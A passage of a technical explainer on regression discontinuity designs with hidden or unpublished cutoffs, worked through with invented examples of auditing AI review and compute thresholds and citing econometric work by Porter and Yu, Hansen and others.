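# Regression discontinuity with an unknown cutoff, and what it offers for auditing AI thresholds

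## What is a regression discontinuity, and what is missing when the cutoff is hidden?

A regression discontinuity (RD) design measures the effect of a rule that depends on a number. For example, a college might award scholarships to students above a certain exam mark, or a hospital might scan patients above a certain blood value. A researcher then compares people just above the cutoff with people just below it. Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare (2019), in *The Regression Discontinuity Design*, trace the method to a 1960 study by Thistlethwaite and Campbell of students whose test scores earned them an honorary certificate. Economists later adopted it widely, and political scientists and medical researchers now use it too. In nearly all of this work, the researcher knows the cutoff. The method is harder to use when the organization applying the rule keeps the cutoff secret, or when its staff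 use a different cutoff from the official one.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers often set thresholds for advanced AI by amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or by number of users. They also describe "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, so an outsider may have no direct way to check the value at which a review or safeguard actually begins.

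### The sharp design

Suppose a regulator tests every new AI model for hazardous abilities, scores it from 10 to 100, and sends every model scoring 70 or more to an extra review before release. The hazard score is the running variable, the number that the regulator compares with the cutoff of 70. The extra review is the treatment, the term for whatever a model receives by crossing the cutoff. The outcome is what the review is supposed to change, such as the number of serious misuse incidents in a model's first year.

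Suppose that hazard scores are spread evenly over the range and that incidents rise by one for every five points. Unreviewed models then average 6 incidents and reviewed models average 12. Comparing these averages doesn't show the effect of review, because the reviewed models were more dangerous to begin with. An auditor could adjust for measured differences between the two groups, but not for unmeasured ones.

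The average number of incidents rises to 12 as scores approach 70, drops to 9 just past 70, and then rises again. A model scoring 69.9 and one scoring 70.1 are about equally hazardous, but only the second went through review. So review prevents about 3 incidents per model near the cutoff, whereas the crude comparison made it look as if review caused 6.

Reversals like this happen with real data. In *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) reanalyze Meyersson's study of 2,629 Turkish municipalities after the 1994 mayoral elections. Fewer young women finished high school in municipalities with a mayor from an Islamic party than elsewhere. But more finished where such a party had barely won than where it had barely lost.

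In symbols, let X be the score, Y the outcome and c the cutoff, and write E[Y | X = x] for the average outcome among cases with score x. The effect at the cutoff is the limit of that average from above minus its limit from below:

effect at c = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

For the invented gate, this is 9 − 12 = −3. The formula applies to the sharp design, in which the cutoff fully determines treatment. Here, the probability of review is zero below 70 and one at 70 or above.

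Nobody can observe the same model both with and without review, so interpreting the difference at the cutoff as the effect of review requires an assumption. The continuity assumption is that, without the treatment, average outcomes would have changed smoothly through the cutoff. (The formal result also requires this for average outcomes with the treatment.) The assumption fails if something else that affects outcomes also starts at 70. For example, if the regulator also made developers restrict access to the reviewed models, the drop of 3 would combine the effects of review and restricted access. The assumption can also fail if developers can choose which side of the cutoff their models fall on, which is called sorting.

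Researchers can look for violations of the assumption by checking whether cases on the two sides of the cutoff differ in ways the treatment could not have caused. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, describe 156,028 emergency patients whom doctors tested for D-dimer, a blood marker that helps them decide whether to scan for a clot in the lung. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, but the gap was much smaller close to the cutoff. The smaller gap is reassuring, though no such check can prove that the assumption holds.

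No dataset contains a limit, either, so the auditor has to use models at some distance from 70. The bandwidth is the maximum distance at which a model is included. In the invented example, comparing plain averages within ten points of the cutoff gives 10 against 11, an apparent effect of −1. Within two points, the apparent effect is −2.6. Both fall short of the true effect of −3 because plain averages ignore the upward trend in incidents. The standard remedy is local linear regression, which fits a straight line to the cases on each side and compares the two lines at the cutoff. Here it would recover −3 exactly, because the invented trends are straight.

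Real trends bend, and then the choice of bandwidth matters a good deal. A wide one makes the straight line a poor description, which biases the estimate; a narrow one leaves few cases, which makes it noisy. For bandwidth h and n cases, Cattaneo and colleagues give the approximate mean squared error of the estimate as

h⁴B² + V/(nh)

where the constants B and V stand for the bias and the noise. The h that minimises this sum shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/5), so an auditor needs 32 times as many cases before the best bandwidth halves. With a few dozen models in all, the window has to be wide, and the answer then leans heavily on the assumed shape of the trend.

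Even a perfect estimate would hold only for models at the cutoff. The figure of −3 applies to models scoring 70, so the regulator still would not know what review achieves for a model scoring 95, which may be the more worrying case. Cattaneo and colleagues give a hypothetical example where the effect is zero at the cutoff but ranges from positive to negative elsewhere. The researcher could not detect this, because nobody observes treated cases below the cutoff or untreated cases above it.

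### The fuzzy design

Most gates leak. Suppose that the regulator reviews 10 percent of models scoring just under 70 anyway, because their developers volunteer, and only 60 percent of those scoring just over it, because the others obtain waivers. Crossing the cutoff now raises the probability of review by 0.5. This is a fuzzy design, and the size of that jump is the compliance rate. If review still prevents 3 incidents wherever it happens, average incidents go from 11.7 just below the line to 10.2 just above it, a drop of only 1.5. The fuzzy formula scales the drop back up:

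effect = (jump in average outcome) ÷ (jump in probability of treatment) = −1.5 ÷ 0.5 = −3

The division works because crossing the line changed the treatment of only half the models, so an average drop of 1.5 across all of them must be an average drop of 3 in that half. Statisticians call the models in that half compliers. The estimate does not apply to the 10 percent that would have been reviewed on either side of the line or the 40 percent that would have gone unreviewed on either side, and those may well be unusual models with unusual developers.

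*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2023) gives two further conditions for reading the ratio this way. First, there must be no defiers, meaning models that would get a review if they scored under 70 and avoid one if they scored over it. Second, crossing the cutoff must affect the outcome only through the treatment. The second condition is easy to break. A developer who learns that a model has scored "high hazard" may tighten its safeguards without waiting for a review, and the formula would then attribute the effect of those safeguards to the review.

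Dividing by the compliance rate also magnifies error. An error of 0.3 incidents in the numerator becomes 0.6 when the rate is 0.5, and 6 when it is 0.05. The ratio is undefined when the rate is zero. For medical studies, Kowalska, van de Wiel and van der Pas (2024), in *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff*, suggest 0.2 as a default minimum for the jump in compliance, partly because a smaller jump makes the whole design questionable.

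The D-dimer study shows how incomplete compliance reduces precision. It examined whether the contrast dye used in the scan harms the kidneys. Cattaneo and Titiunik report that crossing the cutoff changed long-term kidney function by −0.1 on the usual filtration scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.1. The estimated effect of the scan itself, among compliers, was −0.4, with an interval from −4.9 to 4.0. The second interval is nearly four times as wide, which implies a compliance rate of around a quarter. Even with more than 150,000 patients, the study could not exclude a moderate effect of the scan in either direction.

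### Official and operative cutoffs

So far, we have assumed that the cutoff of 70 is known. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) makes this part of the definition, requiring the rule to be "known and verifiable" rather than merely supposed by the researcher. It classifies work on unknown cutoffs under "RD-like" designs. Knowing the cutoff commits the researcher to looking for a jump in one place before seeing the outcomes, and it fixes the point at which to check the continuity assumption.

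The official cutoff is the value in the published law, policy or guideline, and the operative cutoff is the value at which treatment changes in practice. If a regulator publishes 70 and its staff act on 70, the two are the same and the standard method applies unchanged.

Sometimes researchers cannot look up the cutoff. Porter and Yu (2015), in *Regression discontinuity designs with unknown discontinuity points*, mention colleges that award scholarships on an index of applicants' characteristics and may not disclose the cutoff, so that applicants cannot game it and rival colleges cannot undercut it. Privacy rules can also hide a cutoff. Kowalska and colleagues describe a Dutch register of joint replacements in which some hospitals choose how to fix the new joint according to the patient's age. Each hospital sets its own age limit, if it has one. The surgeons know the limit, but researchers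 could not look it up because they could not learn from the register which hospital had treated which patient. In other cases, nobody chose the cutoff. Porter and Yu's other example is the "tipping point" in residential segregation, the minority share of a neighbourhood beyond which white residents leave.

A published cutoff that people do not follow is a different and arguably worse problem than a hidden one. At the time of the D-dimer study, typical guidance recommended a scan above 500 nanograms per millilitre, but some hospitals used 460 or 470. The study could use these local cutoffs because they were known. An auditor who does not know the local cutoffs will still get an answer, but it will be wrong.

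In the invented gate, suppose the published cutoff is still 70, but the regulator's staff actually review every model scoring 74 or above and none below. Models just above and just below 70 are then all unreviewed, so the true jump at 70 is zero. An auditor who trusts the rulebook and fits straight lines to the ten points on each side of 70 would estimate an effect of about +0.4, because the drop at 74 tilts the right-hand line. That would wrongly suggest that review causes incidents, when its real effect, at 74, is −3. Unlike an auditor who knows the cutoff is undisclosed, this one has no warning that anything is missing.

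### What the auditor asks, and what the auditor can see

An auditor can therefore ask where a threshold's trigger is and what crossing it does. Ordinary RD studies estimate only the effect, because the rulebook already gives the location. When the cutoff is hidden or doubtful, these become separate questions that matter to different people. A regulator checking whether a company keeps to its own published threshold needs only the location, which can be estimated from scores and a record of which models received the treatment, without any outcome data. Someone deciding whether to keep the threshold also needs to know the effect.

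The difficulty of either question depends mostly on whether the auditor can see which models were treated. If the design is sharp and the review records are open, the auditor can easily locate the cutoff by sorting the models by score and finding where reviews begin. For example, if the highest-scoring unreviewed model has 73.6 and the lowest-scoring reviewed one has 74.1, the operative cutoff lies between them. Porter and Yu therefore treat this situation as equivalent to a known cutoff.

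In a fuzzy design, the records still help, but both reviewed and unreviewed models appear on each side of the cutoff. The auditor therefore has to estimate statistically the score at which the share of reviewed models jumps, and in a modest sample a jump looks much like a steep but smooth rise. Outcomes can also help, since the incident rate should change abruptly at the same score if review has any effect.

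The hard case, which takes up most of Porter and Yu's paper, is an auditor who has only scores and outcomes. This auditor can locate the gate's trigger only from a break in the incident figures, so a review that doesn't change those figures can't be detected. A break with another cause, such as a hosting company's own limit at 60, looks the same as one caused by the gate.

Leakage also makes the effect ambiguous. An auditor of the leaky gate who couldn't see which models were reviewed would find the drop of 1.5 incidents but have no compliance rate to divide it by. The drop would be the same whether review prevented 1.5 incidents in every model or 3 in half of them.

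## How can a hidden cutoff be located in data?

Suppose an AI company adds safeguards to every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. It doesn't publish the amount, but an auditor can see which models have the safeguards. If the largest model without the safeguards took 6×10²⁵ FLOP and the smallest model with them took 9×10²⁵, the cutoff lies between those two values.

That bracket can already contradict some claims. If the company had announced a cutoff of 10²⁶, the safeguarded model at 9×10²⁵ would show that it applies safeguards below that level. An announced cutoff of 8×10²⁵ would fit the records, but so would 7×10²⁵. Distinguishing between those two would require a model inside the gap, because more models above 9×10²⁵ or below 6×10²⁵ would be consistent with both.

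The precision therefore depends on the gap between neighbouring cases. In the invented hazard gate, where scores spread evenly over 90 points, 90 models would be one point apart on average. The gap around the cutoff would average about two points, because a fixed point is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. With 900 models, the gap around the cutoff would average 0.2 points. Ten times the data makes the estimate of the cutoff ten times as precise, but makes an ordinary average only about three times as precise.

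All of this assumes that the rule has no exceptions. If the company had also safeguarded a model at 5×10²⁵, no single cutoff would fit. Such an exception could arise because the company added the safeguards voluntarily, the compute figure is wrong, or two product lines have different cutoffs. When exceptions are rare, the auditor can choose the cutoff that leaves the fewest. This method fails if only 40 percent of the models above the true cutoff get safeguards, because a cutoff placed above every model would then leave fewer exceptions than the true one.

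### Searching the outcomes

An auditor who has only scores and outcomes can use the difference kernel estimator, as Porter and Yu do. This amounts to running the ordinary RD comparison at every possible cutoff and keeping the cutoff with the largest estimated jump in the outcome.

The auditor first lists the candidates. These are normally the observed scores themselves, without the lowest and highest 15 percent, so that enough cases remain on both sides. For each candidate c, the auditor uses the cases within one bandwidth to estimate the average outcome just to the right, m₊(c), and just to the left, m₋(c). The estimated cutoff is the candidate with the largest squared difference:

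ĉ = the value of c that maximises [m₊(c) − m₋(c)]²

Squaring lets the search pick up a drop as easily as a rise.

How the auditor estimates the two averages strongly affects the search. The table below shows results of the search on noise-free data from the invented gate, where review prevents 3 incidents at scores of 70 and above. Both columns use ten-point windows.

| Candidate score | Difference between plain averages | Difference between fitted lines |
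|---|---|---|
| 50 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| 65 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 68 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 70 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 72 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 75 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 80 | +2.0 | 0.0 |

Comparing plain averages would place the cutoff at least ten points away from the gate. Because incidents rise with the score, the right-hand window always averages 2 more incidents than the left when both are far from the gate. Porter and Yu instead compare fitted lines, as in local linear regression, which removes the trend and identifies 70 as the cutoff.

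Even the fitted lines show a small rise at 65 and 75 that doesn't exist, because the drop at 70 tilts one of the two lines. This is harmless with one gate and little noise, since the search keeps only the largest difference, but it becomes a nuisance when the auditor suspects several gates.

Porter and Yu recommend a smaller bandwidth for finding the cutoff than for measuring the effect, because a little bias interferes more with locating a jump than a little extra noise does. They also suggest plotting moving averages at several bandwidths before any formal analysis, and then checking whether the result holds when the bandwidth changes.

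### Why a location can be easier to learn than an effect

Porter and Yu prove that the error in the estimated cutoff shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This is the same rate as for the bracket, even though the auditor no longer sees which models were treated. The error in the estimated effect shrinks more slowly, as n^(−2/5) at the best bandwidth. With 32 times as many cases, the estimated cutoff becomes 32 times as precise, but the estimated effect only 4 times.

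To see why, suppose the search picks 69 when the true cutoff is 70. It then puts the models scoring between 69 and 70 on the wrong side. Those models had no review, so they average about 3 more incidents than the models just above 70. If α is the jump and ε is the noise in one model's outcome, each misplaced model changes the criterion by about −α² plus or minus 2αε. The first term always lowers the criterion, which counts against 69, while the second can raise or lower it.

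Two or three misplaced models might have unusually few incidents by chance, so the search can easily be wrong by two or three models, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by hundreds. The typical error, measured in models, depends on the size of the jump relative to the noise and not on n. With more data, that number of models spans a narrower range of scores, so the cutoff estimate becomes more precise. The estimate of the effect improves more slowly because it is a difference between two averages.

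The theorem assumes that the noise in the outcome has a continuous distribution, which excludes yes/no outcomes such as whether a model refused a request. Strictly, it also excludes small whole-number counts, such as the incidents in the invented gate. Porter and Yu use this condition to guarantee a unique answer, because several candidate cutoffs can tie when outcomes are discrete. An auditor can still run the search on such data but can't cite the theorem as evidence that the result is accurate. A refusal rate over thousands of requests per model would come much closer to meeting the condition.

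Porter and Yu's simulations support the theory, with much smaller errors for the cutoff's location than for the effect. But the simulations were easier than most audits of AI models would be, because the jump was five times the standard deviation of the noise, there were 500 cases, and the search covered only a fifth of the range.

### Threshold regression

Narrow windows ignore most of the data, which is a serious problem for an auditor with a few dozen models. Threshold regression uses all of it. Hansen (2000), in *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation*, splits the sample at each candidate cutoff, fits one regression to the cases below and another to the cases above, and adds up the squared errors. The estimated threshold is the candidate with the smallest total. This method requires a stronger assumption about the shape of the relationship on each side of the cutoff. If incidents follow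 a curve and the auditor fits straight lines, the search may put the threshold wherever two lines best approximate the curve.

Hansen also gives a practical way to express uncertainty about the location. Write S(c) for the sum of squared errors at candidate c, and compute

LR(c) = n × [S(c) − S(ĉ)] ÷ S(ĉ)

LR(c) is zero at the best candidate and grows as the fit worsens. The 95 percent confidence region contains every candidate with LR(c) at most 7.35. This limit assumes that the noise is equally large throughout, and Hansen gives a correction for when it isn't. The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate doesn't work here, because the error in a threshold estimate doesn't follow a bell curve.

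Hansen's own example shows how wide these regions can be. Economists had suggested that poor and less poor countries follow different growth patterns, and Hansen searched 96 countries for the level of output per working-age person in 1960 that separates them. The best estimate was $863, with a 95 percent region from $594 to $1,794. Forty of the 96 countries fall inside that region, even though it may look fairly tight on a graph, and the data can't be used to determine which group those 40 belong to. An audit of a compute threshold should likewise report how many models have an uncertain status, as well as how many FLOP the region spans.

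Hansen's formula for the distribution of the error also gives a rough planning rule. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the jump is δ, the estimate will be within about 11 × (σ/δ)² cases of the truth 95 percent of the time. If incidents in the invented gate example scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 3, the same as the effect of review, the margin is about 11 models on either side. That is about 1.1 points with 900 models and about 11 points with 90. If the standard deviation is 6, the margin grows to 44 models, so an auditor with a sample of 90 could learn almost nothing about where the gate is.

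The rule is only an approximation for large samples. In Hansen's simulations, regions designed to contain the true threshold in 90 percent of samples did so in as few as 80 percent when the jump was small. When the jump was large, the regions were wider than necessary and contained the threshold in up to 99 percent of samples.

### Searching the treatment records

When a gate leaks and the records are open, the auditor can instead search for a jump in the share of treated models, such as the jump from 10 to 60 percent in the leaky gate. The same search works, with reviewed models coded as 1 and the others as 0.

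Treatment records are usually much more informative than outcomes. Leakage halves the drop in incidents to 1.5. If the standard deviation is still 3, then by the planning rule a search of the outcomes would locate the cutoff to within about 44 models on either side. A search of the review records would locate it to within 4 to 11.

Porter and Yu combine the two sources by choosing the candidate that maximises the squared jump in the outcome plus the squared jump in the treatment probability. They expect this to be more precise than using outcomes alone. However, the sum depends on the outcome's units. A jump in probability can't exceed 1, while the same jump in incidents could be recorded as 1.5 per model or 1,500 per thousand models, and in the second case the treatment records would barely affect the choice. An auditor would have to put the two jumps on a common scale first.

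A steep but smooth rise can look like a jump. Suppose that staff use their discretion around a score of 70, so the share of models reviewed climbs in a straight line from 10 percent at 68 to 60 percent at 72. There is no jump at 70, yet lines fitted in ten-point windows on either side of it would show a jump of 32 percentage points. In two-point windows the apparent jump vanishes, whereas a real jump of 50 points would remain. Narrowing the windows is therefore a way to check whether a jump is real, but it requires enough data near 70. With 90 models, only about four have scores between 68 and 72.

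*Jumpy or Kinky?* (Dong, 2010) discusses two real examples of this problem. In a study of schools that held back pupils who failed summer tests, the share held back fell rapidly over a narrow range just below the passing mark, rather than dropping at the mark itself. In the second example, the share of people in the United States who have retired clearly follows a different slope after 65, the age of full social security benefits in that study, but the graph does not make clear whether there is also a small jump at 65. Badly measured scores can blur a true jump in a similar way, which is a particular worry for training compute.

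### Automated searches

The methods so far assume the auditor knows which number the gate depends on. Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018) drop that assumption in *Automated Local Regression Discontinuity Design Discovery*. Their program, LoRD3, takes a table of cases with many measured characteristics and searches for places where treatment jumps.

The program starts by fitting a smooth curve to treatment status. It then groups each case with its nearest neighbours and splits the group in two in many different ways. For each split, it measures how much better the data fit a different shift from the curve on each side than a single shift for the whole group. The splits with the greatest improvement are the likely cutoffs. The program then discards any where cases pile up on one side or where some other characteristic also jumps.

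The search for a cutoff uses data on treatment but not on outcomes. Researchers can therefore use one discovered cutoff to study many outcomes, and chance patterns in those outcomes can't affect its estimated location.

Herlands and colleagues tested the program on data whose rules they already knew. In one dataset, a school gave extra help to students who scored below 215 on a mathematics test. From the records of 2,606 students, the program found the break at 215 and attributed it to the test score rather than age, the other candidate. Because the design was sharp, bracketing would also have found the cutoff once somebody had picked the right variable. But the program still found it after the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the treatment records.

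In a second dataset, covering 2.2 million emergency department visits in five American states, the program searched for ages at which insurance coverage changed abruptly. It found breaks at 19 and at 23 years and 3 months, close to the ages when insurers stopped covering non-students and full-time students, respectively, on their parents' plans. Four of five general-purpose methods for detecting change points returned only one age, about 17, and the fifth found 19 but missed 23.

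LoRD3 also flagged a break at 16 years and 10 months, and a weaker one in private insurance at 25 years and 4 months. Herlands and colleagues suggest these may be useful leads for research but identify no rule behind them. The breaks could reflect real rules, or places where the smooth curve fits badly. For an auditor, a break in the data is a reason to ask the company what happens at that score, but it doesn't establish that the company applies a cutoff there.

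Reese's *Estimating Unknown Cut-points in Regression Discontinuity and Kink Designs* (2024) describes a simpler method. Reese divides the running variable into quantiles, runs a standard RD at each boundary, and keeps the boundary with the largest and most significant effect. Reese mentions "obscured or non-public policy criteria" as one use, which is very close to the auditor's problem. Kowalska and colleagues instead estimate the cutoff and the effect together in a single Bayesian model.

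### Cutoffs that vary, and rules that bend

An organization may have more than one cutoff. Suppose a regulator reviews consumer products scoring 65 or more and business products scoring 75 or more. If there are equal numbers of each, the pooled data show two drops of 1.5 incidents and no drop of 3. Porter and Yu suggest searching for multiple cutoffs sequentially. The auditor finds the largest jump, removes the data within two bandwidths of it, and repeats the search until a test detects no further jump. Porter and Yu warn that this tends to find too many cutoffs, because each round adds another chance of a false alarm.

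If the auditor knows the groups, it is better to separate them and bracket or search for the cutoff in each one. If the groups are unknown, a program can look for them. *Automated Detection of Causal Inference Opportunities* describes a search for subgroups with their own treatment thresholds. A rule may also combine several measurements, such as compute and number of users, so that the cutoff is a line on a chart instead of a point on a scale. *Threshold Regression With a Threshold Boundary* (Yu and Fan, 2021) extends threshold regression to such boundaries. But each added measurement spreads the same cases more thinly. In simulations by Herlands and colleagues, LoRD3 became less accurate as the number of possible running variables grew.

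A cutoff that changes over time causes a similar problem. Suppose a regulator gradually raises its cutoff from 68 to 72 over two years and applies it strictly every day. In the pooled records, the share of reviewed models climbs smoothly between 68 and 72, as it would if staff were using their discretion. The auditor can distinguish the two cases by looking at shorter periods, or by letting the cutoff depend on the date and searching for its starting value and rate of change together. Both methods require dated records and more cases.

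Some rules have no jump at the cutoff. A regulator might require one extra day of testing for every point above 70, so a model scoring 71 gets one day and one scoring 90 gets twenty. Outcomes would then change slope at 70 without jumping, which statisticians call a kink. Dong shows that when the treatment probability has a kink at a known cutoff, researchers can still estimate the effect of treatment by dividing the change in the outcome's slope by the change in the treatment probability's slope.

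An unknown kink is harder to find than an unknown jump, because cases just on either side of a kink look almost the same. If the auditor uses a threshold regression that allows for a jump when the true change is a kink, the error in the estimated location shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, according to *Robust inference for threshold regression models*. A thousand times the data would then make the estimate only ten times as precise. *Endogenous Kink Threshold Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows for a running variable that is related to unmeasured influences on the outcome, as a hazard score might well be.

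### Is there a cutoff at all?

A search for the largest jump always returns a candidate cutoff, even if there is no gate. Suppose an auditor has 90 models, no regulator reviews any of them, and incidents scatter around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 3. The auditor removes the trend and compares two-point windows, each holding two models. At any one candidate cutoff, the difference between the windows has a standard deviation of 3 incidents.

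Porter and Yu point out that candidate cutoffs more than two bandwidths apart give practically independent results. The range of 90 points therefore allows about 22 independent comparisons. If the auditor applies the usual 5 percent test to each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²², or 68 percent. The largest of the 22 differences will typically be about 6.5 incidents, more than twice the effect of the real gate in the earlier examples. Testing the candidates in between raises both figures.

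Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, derived the correct critical values for a broad class of such searches. Ordinary tests are invalid here because the cutoff is a parameter that exists only if there is a jump. Without a jump, no location is better than another, and the test statistic is the largest of many chance results. Andrews (2003), a corrigendum, gives more accurate tables. For a change in one parameter at the 5 percent level, the critical value is 3.79 when testing a single point in the middle of the data and 8.68 when searching the middle 70 percent. Searching therefore raises the jump an auditor needs from about two standard errors to nearly three.

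These tables suit models that use the whole sample on both sides of the candidate cutoff. They don't apply directly to searches with narrow windows, and the existing theory for those searches works poorly. Porter and Yu cite earlier simulations in which a test based on the largest local jump gave false alarms far more often than it should have.

Their own test does not require picking a candidate cutoff. The auditor fits one smooth curve to all the data, as if there were no jump, and examines the errors. Near a real jump, the curve is too high for a run of neighbouring cases on one side and too low for a run on the other. Neighbouring errors therefore tend to have the same sign, so their products are mostly positive. Without a jump, positive and negative products roughly cancel. The test statistic sums these products over all pairs of close neighbours.

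To judge whether the total is unusually large, Porter and Yu use a wild bootstrap. The auditor keeps every score and every fitted value but multiplies each error by either −0.62 (with probability 0.72) or 1.62 (probability 0.28), chosen at random. This keeps the size of the noise about the same while breaking up any runs of errors with the same sign. The auditor then refits the curve, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the real statistic exceeds 95 percent of the artificial ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis of no jump. In the simulations, the false alarm rate was about right only when the bandwidth was small, because with a large bandwidth the test also reacts to kinks.

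Herlands and colleagues apply the same principle to automated searches. They generate artificial treatment records from the smooth curve, run the entire search on each set, and record the highest score. They accept a break in the real data only if its score exceeds 95 percent of those highest scores. This approach works for any search, including Reese's. Each artificial set has to go through every step that the auditor took on the real data, because the ordinary p-value of the highest-scoring candidate does not account for the other candidates tested.

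Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, shows how a plausible threshold can fail such a test. Some economists had argued that growth slows once government debt passes a certain share of national income. Hansen searched 218 years of American data for a kink and found the best fit at 43.8 percent. In that fit, growth rises slightly with debt below the kink and falls above it. But when Hansen repeated the search on simulated data with no kink, 15 percent of the simulations gave a stronger result. The data are therefore compatible with a straight line and no threshold.

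They don't rule out a threshold either. Hansen estimated that the test would detect a change in slope as large as the one in the data only about 70 percent of the time. An auditor with a few dozen models would often have much less power, so failing to find a jump is weak evidence that a company has no gate.

A published cutoff makes the test easier to pass. An auditor who decides in advance to test only the official value of 70 makes one comparison, so a jump of about two standard errors is enough. If the auditor finds no jump at 70 and starts looking elsewhere, the stricter standard applies again.

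## Can the effect be trusted when the cutoff was estimated too?

An auditor who has found a convincing jump still has to measure the effect, and the estimated cutoff is probably slightly off. Even a small error can greatly distort the estimated effect, because RD gives the most weight to the cases next to the cutoff, which are the ones a misplaced cutoff puts on the wrong side.

### The cost of a misplaced cutoff

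In the sharp version of the invented gate, review prevents 3 incidents at scores of 70 and above. Suppose the auditor uses 71 as the cutoff, with a ten-point bandwidth. The left-hand window runs from 61 to 71, and its last tenth, from 70 to 71, contains reviewed models. If outcomes were otherwise flat, comparing plain averages would lose a tenth of the effect. Fitting a line would lose much more, because the misplaced models sit at the end of the line, where the auditor reads its height to estimate the effect.

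The loss has a simple formula when outcomes are flat apart from the jump, the effect is constant, and the line gives equal weight to every case in the bandwidth. Let u be a case's distance from the assumed cutoff, as a share of the bandwidth. The case's influence on the height of the line at the cutoff is 4 − 6u, where the average is 1. If the cutoff is wrong by a share d of the bandwidth, adding up the influence of the misplaced cases gives

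share of the effect lost = 4d − 3d²

An error of 10 percent of the bandwidth therefore reduces the estimated effect by 37 percent. An error of one third of the bandwidth reduces it to zero, and a larger error gives it the wrong sign. The formula also holds for the invented gate, because fitted lines absorb a steady upward trend. The auditor trusted a published cutoff of 70 when staff were using 74, so the estimate had the wrong sign and the auditor wrongly concluded that review caused incidents.

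Many researchers give extra weight to cases near the cutoff, which makes an error in the cutoff more damaging. With weights that fall steadily to zero at the edge of the bandwidth, a cutoff error of 10 percent of the bandwidth shrinks the estimated effect by 51 percent. A wider bandwidth reduces the loss because a one-point error is a smaller share of it. With equal weights and a 20-point bandwidth, using a cutoff of 71 instead of 70 shrinks the estimate by only 19 percent, but the trend then has to be straight over twice the distance.

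### Why the fuzzy ratio may move less

If the gate leaks and the auditor has the review records, the estimated effect is the jump in incidents divided by the jump in the probability of review. A misplaced cutoff shrinks both jumps. If the trends are straight and the auditor uses the same bandwidth to estimate both jumps, the jumps shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The table shows this for the leaky gate, with ten-point windows and no noise in the jumps.

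| Error in the cutoff | Jump in incidents | Jump in review probability | Ratio | Standard error, relative to the correct cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −1.50 | 0.50 | −3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 points | −1.21 | 0.40 | −3 | 1.2 |
| 1 point | −0.95 | 0.32 | −3 | 1.6 |
| 2 points | −0.48 | 0.16 | −3 | 3.1 |
| 3 points | −0.11 | 0.04 | −3 | 14 |

The ratio does not change, but its uncertainty grows as the estimated compliance rate shrinks. If the cutoff is off by one point, the auditor would need about two and a half times as many models to recover the lost precision. If it is off by three points, the estimate is useless in practice. In HIV treatment records that Kowalska and colleagues reanalyzed, moving the cutoff likewise changed the estimated compliance rate proportionally more than it changed the estimated effect.

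This protection requires review records, and an auditor can easily lose it by using different bandwidths for incidents and reviews. With a ten-point bandwidth for incidents and a five-point bandwidth for reviews, a one-point error in the cutoff shrinks the jump in incidents to 63 percent of its true size and the jump in reviews to 32 percent. The estimated effect then nearly doubles, from −3 to −5.9.

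### The large-sample result

Porter and Yu nevertheless prove that estimating the cutoff costs nothing in large samples. Write α̂(c) for the estimated effect at c, ĉ for the estimated cutoff and c₀ for the true one. As the sample grows,

√(nh) × [α̂(ĉ) − α̂(c₀)] → 0

The noise in any estimate of the effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nh), so the formula implies that the error from using ĉ becomes negligible next to noise the auditor would face anyway. An auditor with enough data can treat the estimated cutoff as known and report the usual confidence interval. The same holds for the fuzzy ratio, and for each of several cutoffs if they are far enough apart.

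This follows because the search misplaces a roughly constant number of cases while the number in the window keeps growing. When the jump is as large as the standard deviation of the noise, Hansen's approximation implies an average miss of about three cases. The next table shows how three misplaced models would change the estimate in the sharp gate, assuming that the jump and the standard deviation of the noise are both 3 incidents and that the miss is unrelated to the noise in the outcomes.

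| Models in each window | Incidents lost from the effect of 3 | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The misplaced cutoff hardly matters when each window has 1,000 models, but it removes almost the whole effect when each has 10, as in a sample of 90 models with ten-point windows.

The theorem also has conditions that an auditor of AI models can't take for granted, such as the jump keeping a fixed size as the sample grows. Even when it does, if the jump is half the size of the noise, the estimated cutoff misses the true one by about 12 models on average. With 90 models in all, a ten-point window holds fewer than that.

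The theorem also requires cases near the cutoff, so Porter and Yu assume that the density of scores stays above some positive minimum throughout the range they search. They allow the density to change slope at the cutoff, which can happen when people try to influence their scores without controlling them exactly. But they rule out a jump in the density, and therefore precise sorting. If developers could stop training just short of a compute threshold, the theorem would not apply.

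In Porter and Yu's simulations, the accuracy of the effect estimate depended on the bandwidth used to locate the cutoff. With the best bandwidth for that task, the error in the effect was almost the same as with a known cutoff, but a poor bandwidth biased the location and made the effect estimate considerably worse. The choice mattered most in a setup where the outcome rose toward the cutoff and fell after it. In that setup, a bandwidth suited to estimating the effect was a bad one for locating the cutoff. In another setup, with the same slope on both sides, a single bandwidth worked for both. An auditor won't know in advance which setup the data resemble.

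### Exaggeration from searching

The cutoff errors discussed so far are unrelated to the noise in the outcomes, as they would be if the cutoff came from a rulebook or another dataset, and they pull the estimated effect toward zero. When the auditor finds the cutoff by searching the same outcomes, the search introduces a bias away from zero.

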